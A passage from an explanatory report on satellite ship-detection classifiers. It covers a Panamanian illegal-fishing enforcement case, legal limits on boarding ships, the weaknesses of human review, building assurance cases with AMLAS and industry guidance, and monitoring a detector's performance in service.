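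The ministry then asked for help from the Joint Analytical Cell, a group of nonprofits that supports countries with few resources. Its analysts used Skylight to find 16 vessels in one large image from 17 January. Three days later, the navy-like National Aeronaval Service sent 30 people on a multipurpose ship and two interceptors, according to Panamá América's *Capturan varias embarcaciones involucradas en actividades de pesca ilegal en área protegida*.

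So the image came in the middle of the chain, when ARAP already had signals from the vessel monitoring system (VMS), which reports positions to the regulator. This is roughly the order that follows from the cost-loss rule, with cheap checks first and a boarding last. Skylight confirmed that the vessels were there, including some that were not broadcasting on AIS. Failing to broadcast was not necessarily an offence, because the boats were only 10.5 to 17.8 metres long and the international AIS requirement exempts fishing vessels.

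The cases then went in an unexpected direction:

| | Seven seized vessels | Fourteen other vessels |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | caught in the reserve, but most had no VMS | VMS tracks |
| First decision by ARAP | dismissed all seven cases | fined all fourteen owners |
| After appeal | – | eight fines cut, one of them to zero |

The regulator had the weakest cases against the seven boats that the authorities had physically caught. ARAP's head, Eduardo Carrasquilla, told Mongabay that several of them had no VMS, so there was too little satellite information to prove they had been fishing, and that none had gear in the water when the patrol arrived. Joana Abrego, legal manager of the nonprofit that obtained the files, replied that two of the seven had VMS and that the law required it on the others. Carrasquilla cited a different law that he said took precedence.

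The tracks supported fines for the other fourteen, but not the full amounts. ARAP had first based the fines on the value of the tuna landed, and on appeal it could not show that all of it came from the reserve. The largest remaining fine was $12,000, and eight owners had to pay $10,000 each. Fishers publicly protested that the boats had only been passing through.

Global Fishing Watch notes that longliners spend long periods moving slowly, which a non-expert can easily mistake for fishing. Its analysts therefore looked at each whole voyage, not only the hours inside the reserve, and helped the authorities check their reports against logbooks and landing declarations where these existed. Panamanian law also forbids sailing through the reserve below six knots on an irregular course, and a track can show a breach of that rule without proof that a line was in the water. Gaps made some tracks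 weaker evidence, and one vessel had 39 gaps while inside the reserve.

The environment ministry ran separate proceedings and imposed sanctions on 13 of the 21 vessels. By July 2026 the sanctions were still under appeal, and the ministry had returned the seized boats to their owners. The prosecutor had also opened criminal proceedings, but their status was not public.

The fines alone probably cannot show whether the operation was worth its cost, because the main benefit would be deterrence. Global Fishing Watch reports less illegal activity in the reserve a year later, and a ministry official told Grist that vessel activity had declined substantially, but Global Fishing Watch and the ministry both took part in the operation. Images from before and after would be better evidence than tracking data, which would also show a decline if crews had learned to switch their transmitters off.

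Carrasquilla has announced that 119 more vessels will have to carry VMS, which would extend the requirement to 61% of the country's longliners. That addresses the gap in the seven dismissed cases more directly than a better ship detector would, because the patrol had already found those boats but ARAP lacked a record of what they had been doing.

### What it takes to board or seize a ship

A foreign ship on the high seas has much more protection than the Panamanian boats that Panama's patrols stopped in Panamanian waters. Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, unless another treaty gives it wider powers, a warship may board a foreign ship only on reasonable grounds for suspecting that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, has no nationality, or is hiding that it has the same nationality as the warship. The warship's crew must check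 the ship's papers first and may search further only if suspicion remains. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to warrant it, the ship has a right to compensation for any loss. That compensation is part of $H$ in the cost-loss rule.

Article 110 does not list illegal fishing, sanctions evasion or a silent AIS transmitter as grounds for boarding a ship. An unmatched detection therefore gives no right to board, but it may lead to evidence that does, for instance if closer study shows that the ship flies a false flag and may have no nationality.

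American sanctions cases show that seizing a ship involves much more than detecting it. A magistrate judge authorised the seizure of the tanker Skipper on 26 November 2025, and US authorities carried it out in international waters on 10 December, according to the order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In the Matter of the Seizure of the MT Skipper*. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia announced in *U.S. Unseals Warrant for Tanker Seized by Coast Guard* that the Coast Guard boarded the ship after it had left Venezuela. The court later released the 27-page warrant, but heavy redactions left little other information in it, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The public therefore cannot tell how much weight the judge gave to satellite images.

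A satellite image can show that a ship is not at the position it is broadcasting. On 6 July, Sentinel-1 passed over the Skipper's broadcast position and recorded no ship there, according to SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). The tanker is 333 metres long, so radar should have shown it clearly. A dark-vessel alert covers the opposite case, in which a satellite detects a ship that is not broadcasting its position.

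Even so, a false position on one day does not prove a sanctions offence. The government's later complaint, which asks the court to let the United States keep the ship and its oil, covers several years. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off Venezuela* describes satellite pictures and tracking data alongside allegations of false flags, transfers between ships at sea and repeated false positions in 2024 and 2025. The owner asked the court in April to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, a ground that does not depend on the quality of the images. The court had not yet decided when the law firm Reed Smith wrote *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*.

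The legal standard for such a warrant is probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the property is subject to seizure. Courts have not tied it to a percentage, and the 88% in the illustration above is not an estimate of it. Whether satellite detection helps depends on what the government has to show. Even a perfect ship detector would have added almost nothing to the Justice Department's arguments in its affidavits for the yachts Amadea and Tango. The department gave the Amadea's location as the port of Lautoka in Fiji, so nobody needed to detect it, and used bank records and other documents to argue that the yacht belonged to a Russian under sanctions. In the Tango affidavit, it alleged bank fraud, money laundering and breaches of sanctions law.

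Authorities do lose such cases. In 2019 an international tribunal ruled by fifteen votes to seven that Italy had violated freedom of navigation by arresting the Norstar, a Panamanian-flagged ship (Collins, 2019, *The M/V “Norstar” Case (Panama v. Italy) (ITLOS)*). In an older sanctions case, the EU's General Court found too little evidence linking Iran's shipping line IRISL to nuclear proliferation, according to Seatrade Maritime's *EU court rules sanctions against IRISL should be lifted*. More reliable alerts would not have settled either dispute, because the first was about legal powers and the second was about what IRISL had done.

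### What human review can catch

Services respond to concerns about false alerts by pointing out that a person makes the decision. In the Grist article, Global Fishing Watch and Ai2 say their tools support human judgement and people are responsible for assessing the evidence. According to the article, a flagged vessel may be operating legally, and an ordinary-looking movement may conceal a crime.

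Critics of this arrangement raise two problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them, and to stop looking where the machine has marked nothing. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false alarms. The earlier list of 145 unmatched detections can illustrate their different effects. It held 50 dark vessels, 45 broadcasting ships that the software had failed to match, and 50 false alarms with no ship.

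| Reviewer | Detections passed on | Dark vessels among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| Rejects every false alarm | 95 | 50 | 53% |
| Automation bias: rejects only 15 of the 50 false alarms | 130 | 50 | 38% |
| Alarm fatigue: opens half the alerts, judges them perfectly | about 48 | 25 | 53% |

The biased reviewer forwards some false alarms. The tired reviewer misses half the dark vessels but still has high precision, meaning that most of the alerts they forward are right. A service that judged its reviewers by precision would not notice the missed vessels.

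The table also shows that even a perfect judge of images cannot weed out the 45 broadcasting ships, a limit unrelated to psychology. To exclude them, the reviewer has to examine the AIS tracks and consider whether a message could have gone missing.

Reviewers are also likely to make some of the same mistakes as the detector, because the false alarms that reach them are the waves and rocks that look most like ships, and reviewers have only the same few pixels to judge from. A second reviewer looking at the same crop would not help much, but a different kind of information would, such as an infrared band, an earlier image of the place or a sharper picture.

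How a service presents an alert affects what the reviewer can notice. Most platforms deliver an image chip, a small crop centred on the detection. Lehmann shows a chip from a port beside the full radar image, where several ships that the detector missed are visible. A reviewer who received only the chip could have judged that detection correctly without knowing about the other ships. Starboard therefore shows the whole image on its map when the customer has bought it. It also lets analysts hide the detection boxes and search the image before seeing what the software detected, which may help against automation bias.

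Starboard's colours need similar care. A match score of 0.51 gives a white box and 0.49 a yellow one, although the evidence is nearly the same. An analyst can hover over the matched ship's name to see an ellipse showing where the ship could have been. In one of Lehmann's examples, the detection lies only just inside the ellipse, and the box is yellow. The ellipse is much more informative than the colour, because it shows the analyst whether a long gap in the ship's messages has made almost any match possible.

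The number of detections may be the harder problem. Looking at each of Skylight's roughly 290,000 weekly detections for ten seconds would take about 800 hours, a full working week for 20 people. Skylight's software agent, Shippy, now picks out behaviour that may deserve attention and passes it to a person. That should reduce alarm fatigue, and for an understaffed ministry it may be the only practical way to use the data. But it moves part of the decision to the software, because the person reviews what Shippy has selected and probably never sees the rest.

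Economou and colleagues partly address fatigue by citing an argument that false alarms need not destroy trust if users understand why they happen. Suppose a watch officer knows that her alerts are set to be right one time in five because missing a boat is far worse than making an unnecessary flight. She then has less reason to think the system is broken after four flights that find nothing. The argument seems plausible for officers who work with the system every day, but less so for a crew that gets called out at night.

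The disagreement is partly factual, because it depends on how many false alerts reviewers reject, how many real ones they reject by mistake, and how both numbers change towards the end of a long shift. Neither the Grist article nor Lehmann's guide gives these figures. Users who rely on human review to catch false alerts need this information as much as they need the detector's precision.

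## Building an assurance case for a maritime classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. For a ship detector, the main claim might be that its alerts over one reserve are reliable enough for a fisheries ministry to use when deciding on patrol flights. The writers split that claim into smaller ones, for instance that the training images include the reserve's usual weather, or that the detector finds most vessels longer than 25 metres. They keep splitting until a test result or record can support each claim directly. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case, and standards in several industries require one for software.

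The usual methods for assuring software assume that engineers can break each requirement down to individual pieces of code, that people can understand the code, and that testers can measure how much of it their tests cover. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) points out that machine-learned software meets none of these assumptions. No line of code in a ship detector describes an iceberg, and a single image runs nearly all of the network's code, so full test coverage proves very little.

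AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a learned component. It has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces records and one part of the written argument. AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the acceptable level of risk as given. It can help show that a detector misses fewer than one boat in ten, but the coast guard has to decide whether that miss rate is tolerable.

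### Six stages on a wildfire satellite

The closest worked example to a maritime alert is a safety case for a wildfire detector, which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the first fully developed one for any machine-learned component. In the planned system, eight small satellites photograph Oregon. A network on board marks burning areas, and the satellite sends a short text giving the place and time. A fire service then weighs the alert against other reports and decides how to respond, much as a duty officer does with a detection at sea.

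Scoping defines what the system is for, where it will operate and what could go wrong. The team named two hazards. Emergency services could miss a fire, because the network does not detect it or reports the wrong location, or they could travel to a fire that does not exist. A false alert ties up a crew that another fire may need, and frequent false alerts can lead operators to ignore the service or switch it off.

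The requirements stage turns the hazards into measurable limits:

| Requirement on the whole service | Requirement on the network |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 metres | Every marked point less than 6 pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
| Identify 95% of active fires in the images | Identify 95% of real fires above an accepted detection threshold |
| Raise no more false alerts than NASA's existing fire service | No more than 52 false alerts a month |
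| Tell emergency services within three hours of the start | None, because this depends on satellite passes and communications |

The network also had to meet its limits for every land type, fire size, cloud level, time of day and season in scope. The team excluded deserts, the sea, night-time, weak fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres.

The team wrote ten data requirements covering relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For example, the images had to match the planned satellite's sensor and viewing angle, and include scenes with and without fire. In practice, the labelled images came from another satellite, Landsat 8, which recorded them over South America in 2018. An algorithm labelled them, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that it may have labelled intense heat in cities as fire.

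In the learning stage, the developers record how they chose and trained the model, including what did not work. An early network that used tiles of 128 by 128 pixels missed significant areas of fire. The developers switched to 48 by 48 tiles, which included more fires cut off at the edge, as they would be in service. On 1,000 test tiles, the final network had no false positives and eight false negatives.

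A team from another organisation then gathered new images for verification. It chose New Zealand for rainforest, greater Tokyo for cities and the Canadian prairies for grassland, and varied the size of the fires and the amount of cloud. The developers did not know which images contained fires. The network failed on every urban image, with many false detections, so Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for urban areas. In one other image, the network put the fire in the wrong place, and the team had not yet found out why.

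The deployment stage should show that the network still works inside the real system. The satellites had not flown, so the team ran the network on the intended hardware and simulated passes over Oregon with Landsat images. NASA's fire records could not serve as the reference, because the satellite behind them had passed at a different time. The team judged the 921 detections by eye instead, and counted the errors in three ways that differ in how they treat doubtful pixels:

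| Way of counting | Fires missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

### Weak points in the wildfire evidence

Hawkins and colleagues are too generous in writing that the critical count "marginally missed" the limit of 52 false alerts a month. The 96 false alerts came from simulated passes, and eight satellites would presumably make many more passes in a month. Even the moderate count would exceed the limit if it doubled. The limit is also lenient, because 52 is the monthly average of NASA's service for the whole United States, while the new system would cover a single state.

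The team reports that the network identified 99.2% of the fires, but its eight misses are 0.8% of all 1,000 tiles, and it is unclear how many of those tiles contained fires. If only 400 did, the network missed 2% of them. It would meet the 95% requirement as long as at least 160 tiles contained fires, which is likely, but the team should have given the number.

The team found no false positives partly because of how it counted them. A tile counted as a false positive only if the score for its fire-free area fell below 0.99. In a 2,304-pixel tile with no fire, the network could mark 23 pixels as burning and still score 0.99. Those pixels cover about two hectares, more than twice the area of the smallest fire the team classes as large.

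The University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*, guidance from the same project, points to the labels as another cause. The algorithm probably labelled some places as burning that were not. If the network had learned the same mistake, its output would match the labels and the test would count no error. Only the verification images and the simulation revealed the false positives.

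The guidance also describes using human review to make up for a limitation of the network. The service is meant to report only uncontrolled, unintentional fires, but the network cannot distinguish these from other sources of intense heat. The satellite therefore sends a compressed image with each text alert so that an expert on the ground can judge. An image crop beside a dark-vessel alert also lets an expert check the detection.

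AMLAS has since been used in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace, according to *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025). This peer-reviewed journal paper presents the method with an object detector for self-driving cars as its example. Hawkins and colleagues planned to extend the wildfire case to deployment and software updates, but no results from orbit appear to be public. No one appears to have published a comparable case for a satellite ship detector.

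### What a test without failures can show

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of cases and the test cases are independent. The chance that all $n$ cases pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

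If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty.

Zero false positives in 1,000 tiles are therefore compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.3%. A tile covers only about 2 square kilometres, so covering Oregon once would take roughly 120,000 tiles and, at that rate, produce about 370 false alerts. If the satellites covered the state every day, the limit of 52 false alerts a month would allow one in about 70,000 tiles. Demonstrating that rate would take about 210,000 tiles with no false alerts.

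The bound rises to about 4.7/$n$ after one failure and 6.3/$n$ after two. DNV's *AssuranceOps* (2026) argues that reproducible training, automated releases and continuous monitoring are essential but not enough where failures have serious consequences, as with autonomous vessels. Rare failures matter in such cases, and a test of ordinary size cannot rule them out.

Independence is the harder condition to meet at sea. Fifty images of one reef are closer to one test than to fifty, because the detector will probably classify the reef the same way each time. Test planners should give more weight to the number of separate places, ships and spells of weather than to the number of images.

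### A short case for a dark-vessel alert

This example and its numbers are invented. A fisheries ministry looks after a closed reserve of 10,000 square kilometres in the north-west Atlantic, where icebergs drift through in spring. It receives alerts from radar images and, on clear days, from optical ones. The duty officer uses each alert only to decide whether to send a patrol aircraft. The two hazards are that a vessel could fish in the reserve undetected and that the aircraft could fly to a false alert while a real poacher is somewhere else.

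The precision the ministry needs follows from the cost-loss threshold $C/(rL)$, where $C$ is the flight cost of €10,000, $r$ is the chance of arriving in time, and $L$ is the loss avoided. We assume that $r$ is 0.8 in calm seas and 0.5 in rough seas (waves above 2.5 metres). $L$ rises with vessel length because larger vessels take more fish. The ministry sets the minimum recall by judging how many poachers it is willing to miss.

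| Vessel length | Loss avoided | Calm sea: precision | Calm sea: recall | Rough sea: precision | Rough sea: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 m | €100,000 | 13% | 95% | 20% | 90% |
| 25 to 50 m | €50,000 | 25% | 85% | 40% | 70% |
| 10 to 25 m | €20,000 | 63% | 50% | no flight pays | no claim |
| Under 10 m | not estimated | no claim | no claim | no claim | no claim |

For a boat of 10 to 25 metres in rough seas, the formula gives 100%, so even an alert that was certain to be correct would only cover the cost of the flight. The service need not send those alerts to the patrol desk. The ministry also has to measure precision by estimated length, because that is the only length the officer sees, and recall by true length.

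Next, the ministry converts the required precision into a number of false alerts. Suppose 100 passes over the reserve in calm seas include 20 dark vessels of 25 to 50 metres. At 85% recall, the service reports 17 of them. A precision of 25% then allows 51 false alerts in this size group. Some of these are detector errors, and others are ordinary ships whose AIS messages went missing. The ministry might allow 30 for the detector and 21 for the matching software, which gives each developer a limit to test against.

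The data requirements should name the things most likely to use up that allowance:

- **Aircraft.** The optical test images include 300 different airliners over water, on different headings and with and without contrails. The developers can find them through ADS-B. If the detector reports none of the 300 as a vessel, the 95% upper bound on that error is 1%.
- **Icebergs.** The radar images show icebergs of every size class in calm and rough water, and ships among ice. Even a perfect result on the 15 or so ships in ice in C-CORE's test would have left a miss rate of up to 18% possible.
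- **Empty sea.** These scenes are a random sample of passes over the reserve in all seasons, not scenes that an earlier model flagged.
- **Silent vessels.** Their labels come from people or patrols, not from AIS.
- **Unseen sea features.** Nobody can collect images of a feature that nobody has thought of, but developers can rehearse the situation. They train one version of the detector without any icebergs, count how many icebergs it reports as vessels, and repeat the exercise with seaweed and wind turbines.

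If the classifier labels most icebergs as vessels in the rehearsal, the next unfamiliar object will probably cause false alerts too. The rehearsal can also show how many of the icebergs an out-of-distribution score would have flagged, but it uses only features that people already know.

To test recall, the ministry needs ships whose presence it knows from another source. It could time patrol flights to coincide with satellite passes, or use boats that report by VMS but not AIS. To show a recall of 95% for vessels over 50 metres in calm seas, the detector would have to find 59 out of 59. Even a good detector, with a true recall of 97%, would usually fail this test, because it would find all 59 only about one time in six. A larger test could allow one miss in 93 ships, or two in 124. The other four groups in the table need at least 19, 5, 29 and 9 ships, again with no misses. These must be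 different ships, so 19 passes over the same trawler do not count as 19 ships.

The same calculation applies to false alerts per pass. The detector is allowed 0.3 per pass, so ten independent passes with no false alerts would be enough to show that it meets the limit. With three false alerts, the ministry would need 26 passes. The passes should be weeks apart to be independent, because an iceberg that stays in the reserve for a fortnight would appear in several closely spaced passes.

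The written case would then look roughly like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The limits suit the patrol's decision | cost records and results of past flights | the harm from illegal fishing is hard to price |
| The test images resemble the reserve | random passes from a whole year | another year may bring more ice |
| The detector finds enough vessels | patrol flights timed to satellite passes | poachers may use smaller or wooden boats |
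| False alerts stay within the allowance | a sealed test, run once | features that appear in none of the test passes |
| Most unmatched vessels are dark | a trial in which testers delete some AIS messages of known ships | jamming and false AIS positions |
| Officers use the alerts as intended | a trial with alerts whose answers the testers know | attention at the end of a night shift |

The number of dark vessels is also uncertain, and the ministry had to assume a figure to set the allowance. If the patrols deter most poachers and the number falls from 20 to two in 100 passes, the service will report 1.7 real vessels on average and still raise up to 51 false alerts. Precision could then fall to 3%, although the detector is no worse. The ministry should therefore write into the case that it expires if enforcement succeeds.

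The case also supports no decision except the patrol flight.

### What other guidance would add

Bureau Veritas is a classification society, a company that checks ships against technical rules. Its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists 18 documents that an assessor should receive, from the description of intended use to the maintenance plan. Most of its examples concern self-navigating ships, but it also mentions networks that monitor vessel traffic in radar or satellite data.

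Bureau Veritas's most useful addition is a clear division of work. The provider develops the system and evaluates the model, while the deployer adapts, operates and supervises the system and validates it on real operational data. In satellite surveillance, one organisation may do both jobs for hundreds of users. Unless someone runs the deployer's tests for a particular reserve, the ministry that sends the aircraft will have only global scores. Bureau Veritas also asks for a record of conflicts of interest and how the parties handle them, which matters wherever developers test their own model.

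The guidance requires a description of what happens when conditions worsen, with four states. The dark-vessel service could define them as follows (the entries are illustrative):

| State | Condition | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | images and AIS arrive on time, waves below 2.5 m | sends alerts to the patrol desk |
| Degraded | satellite AIS arrives late | marks the alerts as provisional |
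| Fall-back | no AIS for the time of the image | shows detections without the "dark vessel" label |
| Contingency | no usable images | tells the ministry to return to scheduled patrols |

Bureau Veritas grades automation from A0, where people do everything, to A4, where the system acts alone and informs the operator only in an emergency. An alert that leaves the decision to an officer is A1. But software that discards low-scoring detections before anyone sees them acts without approval, so that step is closer to A4. A service could truthfully describe the whole system as "human in the loop" even if it has automated the decision about which vessels to ignore. To prevent overconfidence, the guidance recommends that people cross-check critical outputs and that somebody monitor how far operators rely on the system.

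The European Space Agency, national agencies and industry write shared standards for space projects through ECSS. Its *Machine learning handbook* (2024) is guidance, because the existing ECSS rules on software quality suit predictable control programs but fit learned ones poorly. The handbook excludes Category A, the most critical class of software.

For a maritime case, ECSS would add a failure-mode analysis, a table of how each part can fail and what effects follow. It also recommends a "safety cage", a set of conventional checks around the learned component that keep the whole system out of dangerous states. For a ship detector, these checks might reject an object whose shift in position between wavelength bands implies the speed of an aircraft, or withhold the label "dark vessel" when AIS reception is poor.

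The handbook's rule of thumb for scores is less helpful. It treats an F1 above 0.9 as very good and suggests discarding models below 0.8. A ministry following it would discard Ai2's Landsat detector, which scores 76%. More seriously, the small internal-wave network would pass easily if half the images showed waves, with an F1 of 0.95, but fail if only one in twenty did, because its F1 would be about 0.65. An assurance case that used the rule would have to state the share of targets at which it applied.

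Naval work on optical sensors builds directly on AMLAS. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, a conference talk by Murali (2026), outlines an approach from the defence company Thales UK in which the evidence must meet higher demands as people hand over more of the decision to the system. The system monitors its own health and continues to operate after some faults.

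Murali uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to identify hazards from malfunctions, and SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) to identify those that arise when a working system operates in unsuitable surroundings. Most errors of a maritime classifier belong under SOTIF. When a detector reports an iceberg as a ship, for example, the satellite, the network and the computer have all worked as designed, so an analysis limited to broken parts would miss the error. Results from the naval framework do not appear to be public, so its value for a maritime case is in the questions it raises.

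### Accreditation by a government agency

A small ministry may not have the staff to examine a detector, but a public body could do part of the work for many users. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military and intelligence services, has started a pilot scheme of this kind called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported that the agency wanted to set a new government standard for judging how robust and reliable image-analysis models are.

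According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the methods and robustness of a programme's model development and test procedures. That would catch some recurring faults in maritime tests, such as using images of the same place in both the training and test sets. But sound procedures don't make a model suitable for every use. A detector could earn accreditation for finding warships in harbour and still miss most 15-metre boats in a reserve. The ministry would still have to write the parts of the assurance case that concern its own waters, costs and decisions.

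The scheme appears to be growing. *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, a news report reposted by ISS Tracker, describes a 90-day process for validating companies' algorithms for national security work, and suggests that accredited models could give a firm an advantage. In July 2026, *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) reported that NGA was still developing tools to support accreditation, in connection with a notice that only companies with a top-secret clearance could read in full.

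The secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from an accreditation. No pass marks or lists of accredited models appear to be public. A coast guard that bought an accredited detector would gain something from knowing that specialists had examined its development, but it might not learn how often the detector mistakes a wave for a boat.

### Whether the case becomes paperwork

An assurance case can become a paperwork exercise. The developer usually writes it and wants the customer to accept it, and the customer may already have paid for the system. Anyone can complete Bureau Veritas' list of 18 documents with careful prose and weak evidence, and a thick file with a diagram of claims looks more convincing than a page of test results. The file may also make users less watchful, because they assume somebody has already checked the system.

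The University of York guidance warns that applying AMLAS rigorously costs the provider money without necessarily making the product more valuable. It recommends a lighter version for the maps of burnt land that the same wildfire project sells to commercial users, because errors in the maps don't directly endanger life, people have time to check them before delivery, and the provider can easily update software on the ground. By the same reasoning, a yearly map of fishing activity needs much less assurance than alerts for a rescue service.

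A written case still gives critics specific claims to challenge. Without one, the wildfire team might have published only its internal test results, in which the classifier found 99.2% of fires and raised no false positives. AMLAS required images from people outside the development team, and those images revealed the failures in Tokyo. Outsiders can also see that 96 false alerts from simulated passes do not fit a limit of 52 a month, because Hawkins and colleagues published both numbers.

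That reply works only if a bad result has consequences. After the failures in Tokyo, the team excluded urban areas from the network's use. But when the strictest count of false alerts exceeded the limit, the team described the excess as marginal and still called the safety case compelling. A ministry can guard against this by deciding before the tests which results would stop alerts from going to the patrol desk, and by giving that decision to somebody who did not build the detector.

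## Keeping a classifier reliable in service

The tests in an assurance case cover one model, using data from particular satellites over particular waters. After release, satellites fail, wind farms spread, fishing seasons begin and end, and developers replace the model. A detector can therefore lose accuracy even if its code hasn't changed.

### Six years of ship detection around Denmark

The SatShipAI platform searches Sentinel-1 images of the waters around Denmark. *AI at Sea, Year Six* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2025) reviews the platform's record since 2019, one of very few that cover so long a period. Nasios and Vogklis wrote the platform's software, and outsiders cannot repeat their review because the data are not public.

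Each satellite image becomes available to the platform about seven hours after it is taken, and the software publishes the ships' positions, types and lengths within another ten minutes. Three days later the Danish authorities release their AIS data, and the software matches the detections to it. The team can then see how many of the broadcasting ships the detector found in every image, without extra work.

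The team never retrained or replaced the models, so the yearly figures show how a fixed model fares as its surroundings change. (The detection share is calculated from the two columns before it, and 2021 is left out because the platform processed only one image that year.)

| Year | Images | AIS ships found per image | AIS ships missed per image | Share found | Detections without AIS per image | Ship type correct |
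|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 49 | 64.6 | 27.1 | 70% | 47.5 | 59.7% |
| 2020 | 612 | 62.0 | 40.4 | 61% | 28.4 | 60.4% |
| 2022 | 208 | 59.3 | 34.4 | 63% | 30.3 | 60.7% |
| 2023 | 552 | 61.3 | 45.1 | 58% | 29.2 | 59.8% |
| 2024 | 439 | 59.1 | 51.7 | 53% | 29.3 | 60.0% |
| 2025 (part) | 370 | 64.5 | 47.2 | 58% | 28.8 | 61.4% |

The ship-type classifier was steady, but its score of 60% is modest, since always answering "cargo" would score about 45%. Nasios and Vogklis call the detector consistent too, but the share of broadcasting ships it found fell from 61% in 2020 to 53% in 2024 before partly recovering. They suggest that more small vessels were at sea, perhaps because of changes around the pandemic.

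Extra small boats can only be part of the explanation, because they would add to the misses without reducing the finds. Between 2020 and 2024 the number of broadcasting ships per image rose by about eight, while the number the detector found fell by three. Either there were also fewer large ships, or the images covered different waters, or the detector had become worse at finding the same ships. Recall by length for each year would help separate these explanations, but the published figures combine all six years: 10% for vessels under 10 metres, 31% from 10 to 40 metres, 78% from 40 to 100 metres and 88% above that.

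The record contains even less information about false alarms. About a third of all detections had no AIS match, but nobody measured how many of these were not ships. The matching software also sometimes counted one ship twice, once as a dark vessel and once as an AIS signal with no detection.

Most of the breakdowns had nothing to do with the neural networks:

- The official site for Sentinel-1 data moved, and the team had to rewrite its download software and get new credentials.
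- The separate orbit files, which the software needs to place each image accurately on the map, were often late or had moved.
- The source of the AIS data or the way to access it changed at least three times.
- New wind farms in the Baltic were missing from the platform's exclusion zones, so some turbines appeared as ships.
- When new images stopped arriving, the website went on showing the last one without a warning, and staff had to check by hand whether the feed had resumed.

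Processing failures occurred about once a year and took up to a few hours to fix. The team suspended the platform for part of 2021 and 2022, although Nasios and Vogklis describe the six years as continuous operation. They also blame the drop in images from 2023 to 2024 on the loss of the Sentinel-1B satellite, which had already stopped working in December 2021.

An outside evaluator tested the detector on images from an X-band radar, which uses a shorter wavelength than Sentinel-1, and found its errors acceptable. The paper gives no figures for this test, so the result is weak evidence that the detector can be used safely on another satellite's images, especially since ship-type classifiers transferred badly between radars in other work.

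### A check for each change

Each kind of change needs its own check, because a yearly average can hide several of them at once.

| Change | What can go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A new satellite | small ships fade or noise increases | recall on AIS ships, by length and satellite |
| New image-processing software | brightness shifts, and the scores shift with it | the same raw data through the old and new versions |
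| Season | more small boats, rougher water, ice | comparison with the same month in earlier years |
| Traffic and new structures | turbines appear as ships | a list of positions that raise an alert on every pass |
| A new AIS source | broadcasting ships look dark | messages received per hour, and known ships that should match |
| A retrained model | one type of vessel disappears from the alerts | a sealed test, then old and new models side by side |
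| A stalled feed | old alerts stay on the screen | an alarm on the age of the newest image |

The seasonal check matters because different measures of performance can move in opposite directions. SatShipAI misses the most ships in summer, when small fishing and leisure boats are out. Yet its type accuracy and length estimates are best in those months, since a fishing boat is fairly easy to classify once the detector has found it. Anyone monitoring only type accuracy would therefore not see that detection gets worse in summer.

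For a new satellite, a service can compare the share of broadcasting ships it finds in each satellite's images. To have an 80% chance of noticing a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs roughly this many ships from each satellite:

$$n = \frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

SatShipAI finds 87.5% of ships over 100 metres. To detect a fall to 82.5%, the service would need to check about 800 such ships in images from each satellite. An average image contains 35, so this would take 23 images per satellite, or about two weeks of images at the 2023 rate. Over a remote reserve with one large broadcasting ship per pass, the same check would take 800 passes, so the service would have to rely on evidence from busier waters.

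An update to the processing software is easier to test, provided the image supplier keeps the raw data. The old and new versions can then process the same data, so any difference in the alerts comes from the software. Global Fishing Watch made this kind of comparison in a two-week trial of its new ocean mask.

Running a retrained model alongside the old one saves much of the checking, because an analyst has to check only the alerts on which the two disagree. In a hypothetical trial, each model raises 1,000 alerts, of which 940 coincide. The analyst checks the remaining 60 from each model and finds 45 ships among the new model's alerts and 25 among the old model's. The new model has therefore found 20 more ships with the same number of alerts. But if the 25 ships it missed are all wooden fishing boats, a fisheries ministry may be worse off with the new model.

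The trial cannot reveal ships that both models miss, and it covers only a few weeks. The developers also need to set the threshold again, since the same score can mean something different in a new model. Even then they need to keep checking; the internal-wave service's false-alert rate tripled within about ten days at an unchanged threshold.

### When only the alert comes down

Most services send the whole image to the ground before a model searches it. A satellite can instead run the model on board and send down a short message. This saves transmission time, but the person who receives the message may have no image to check.

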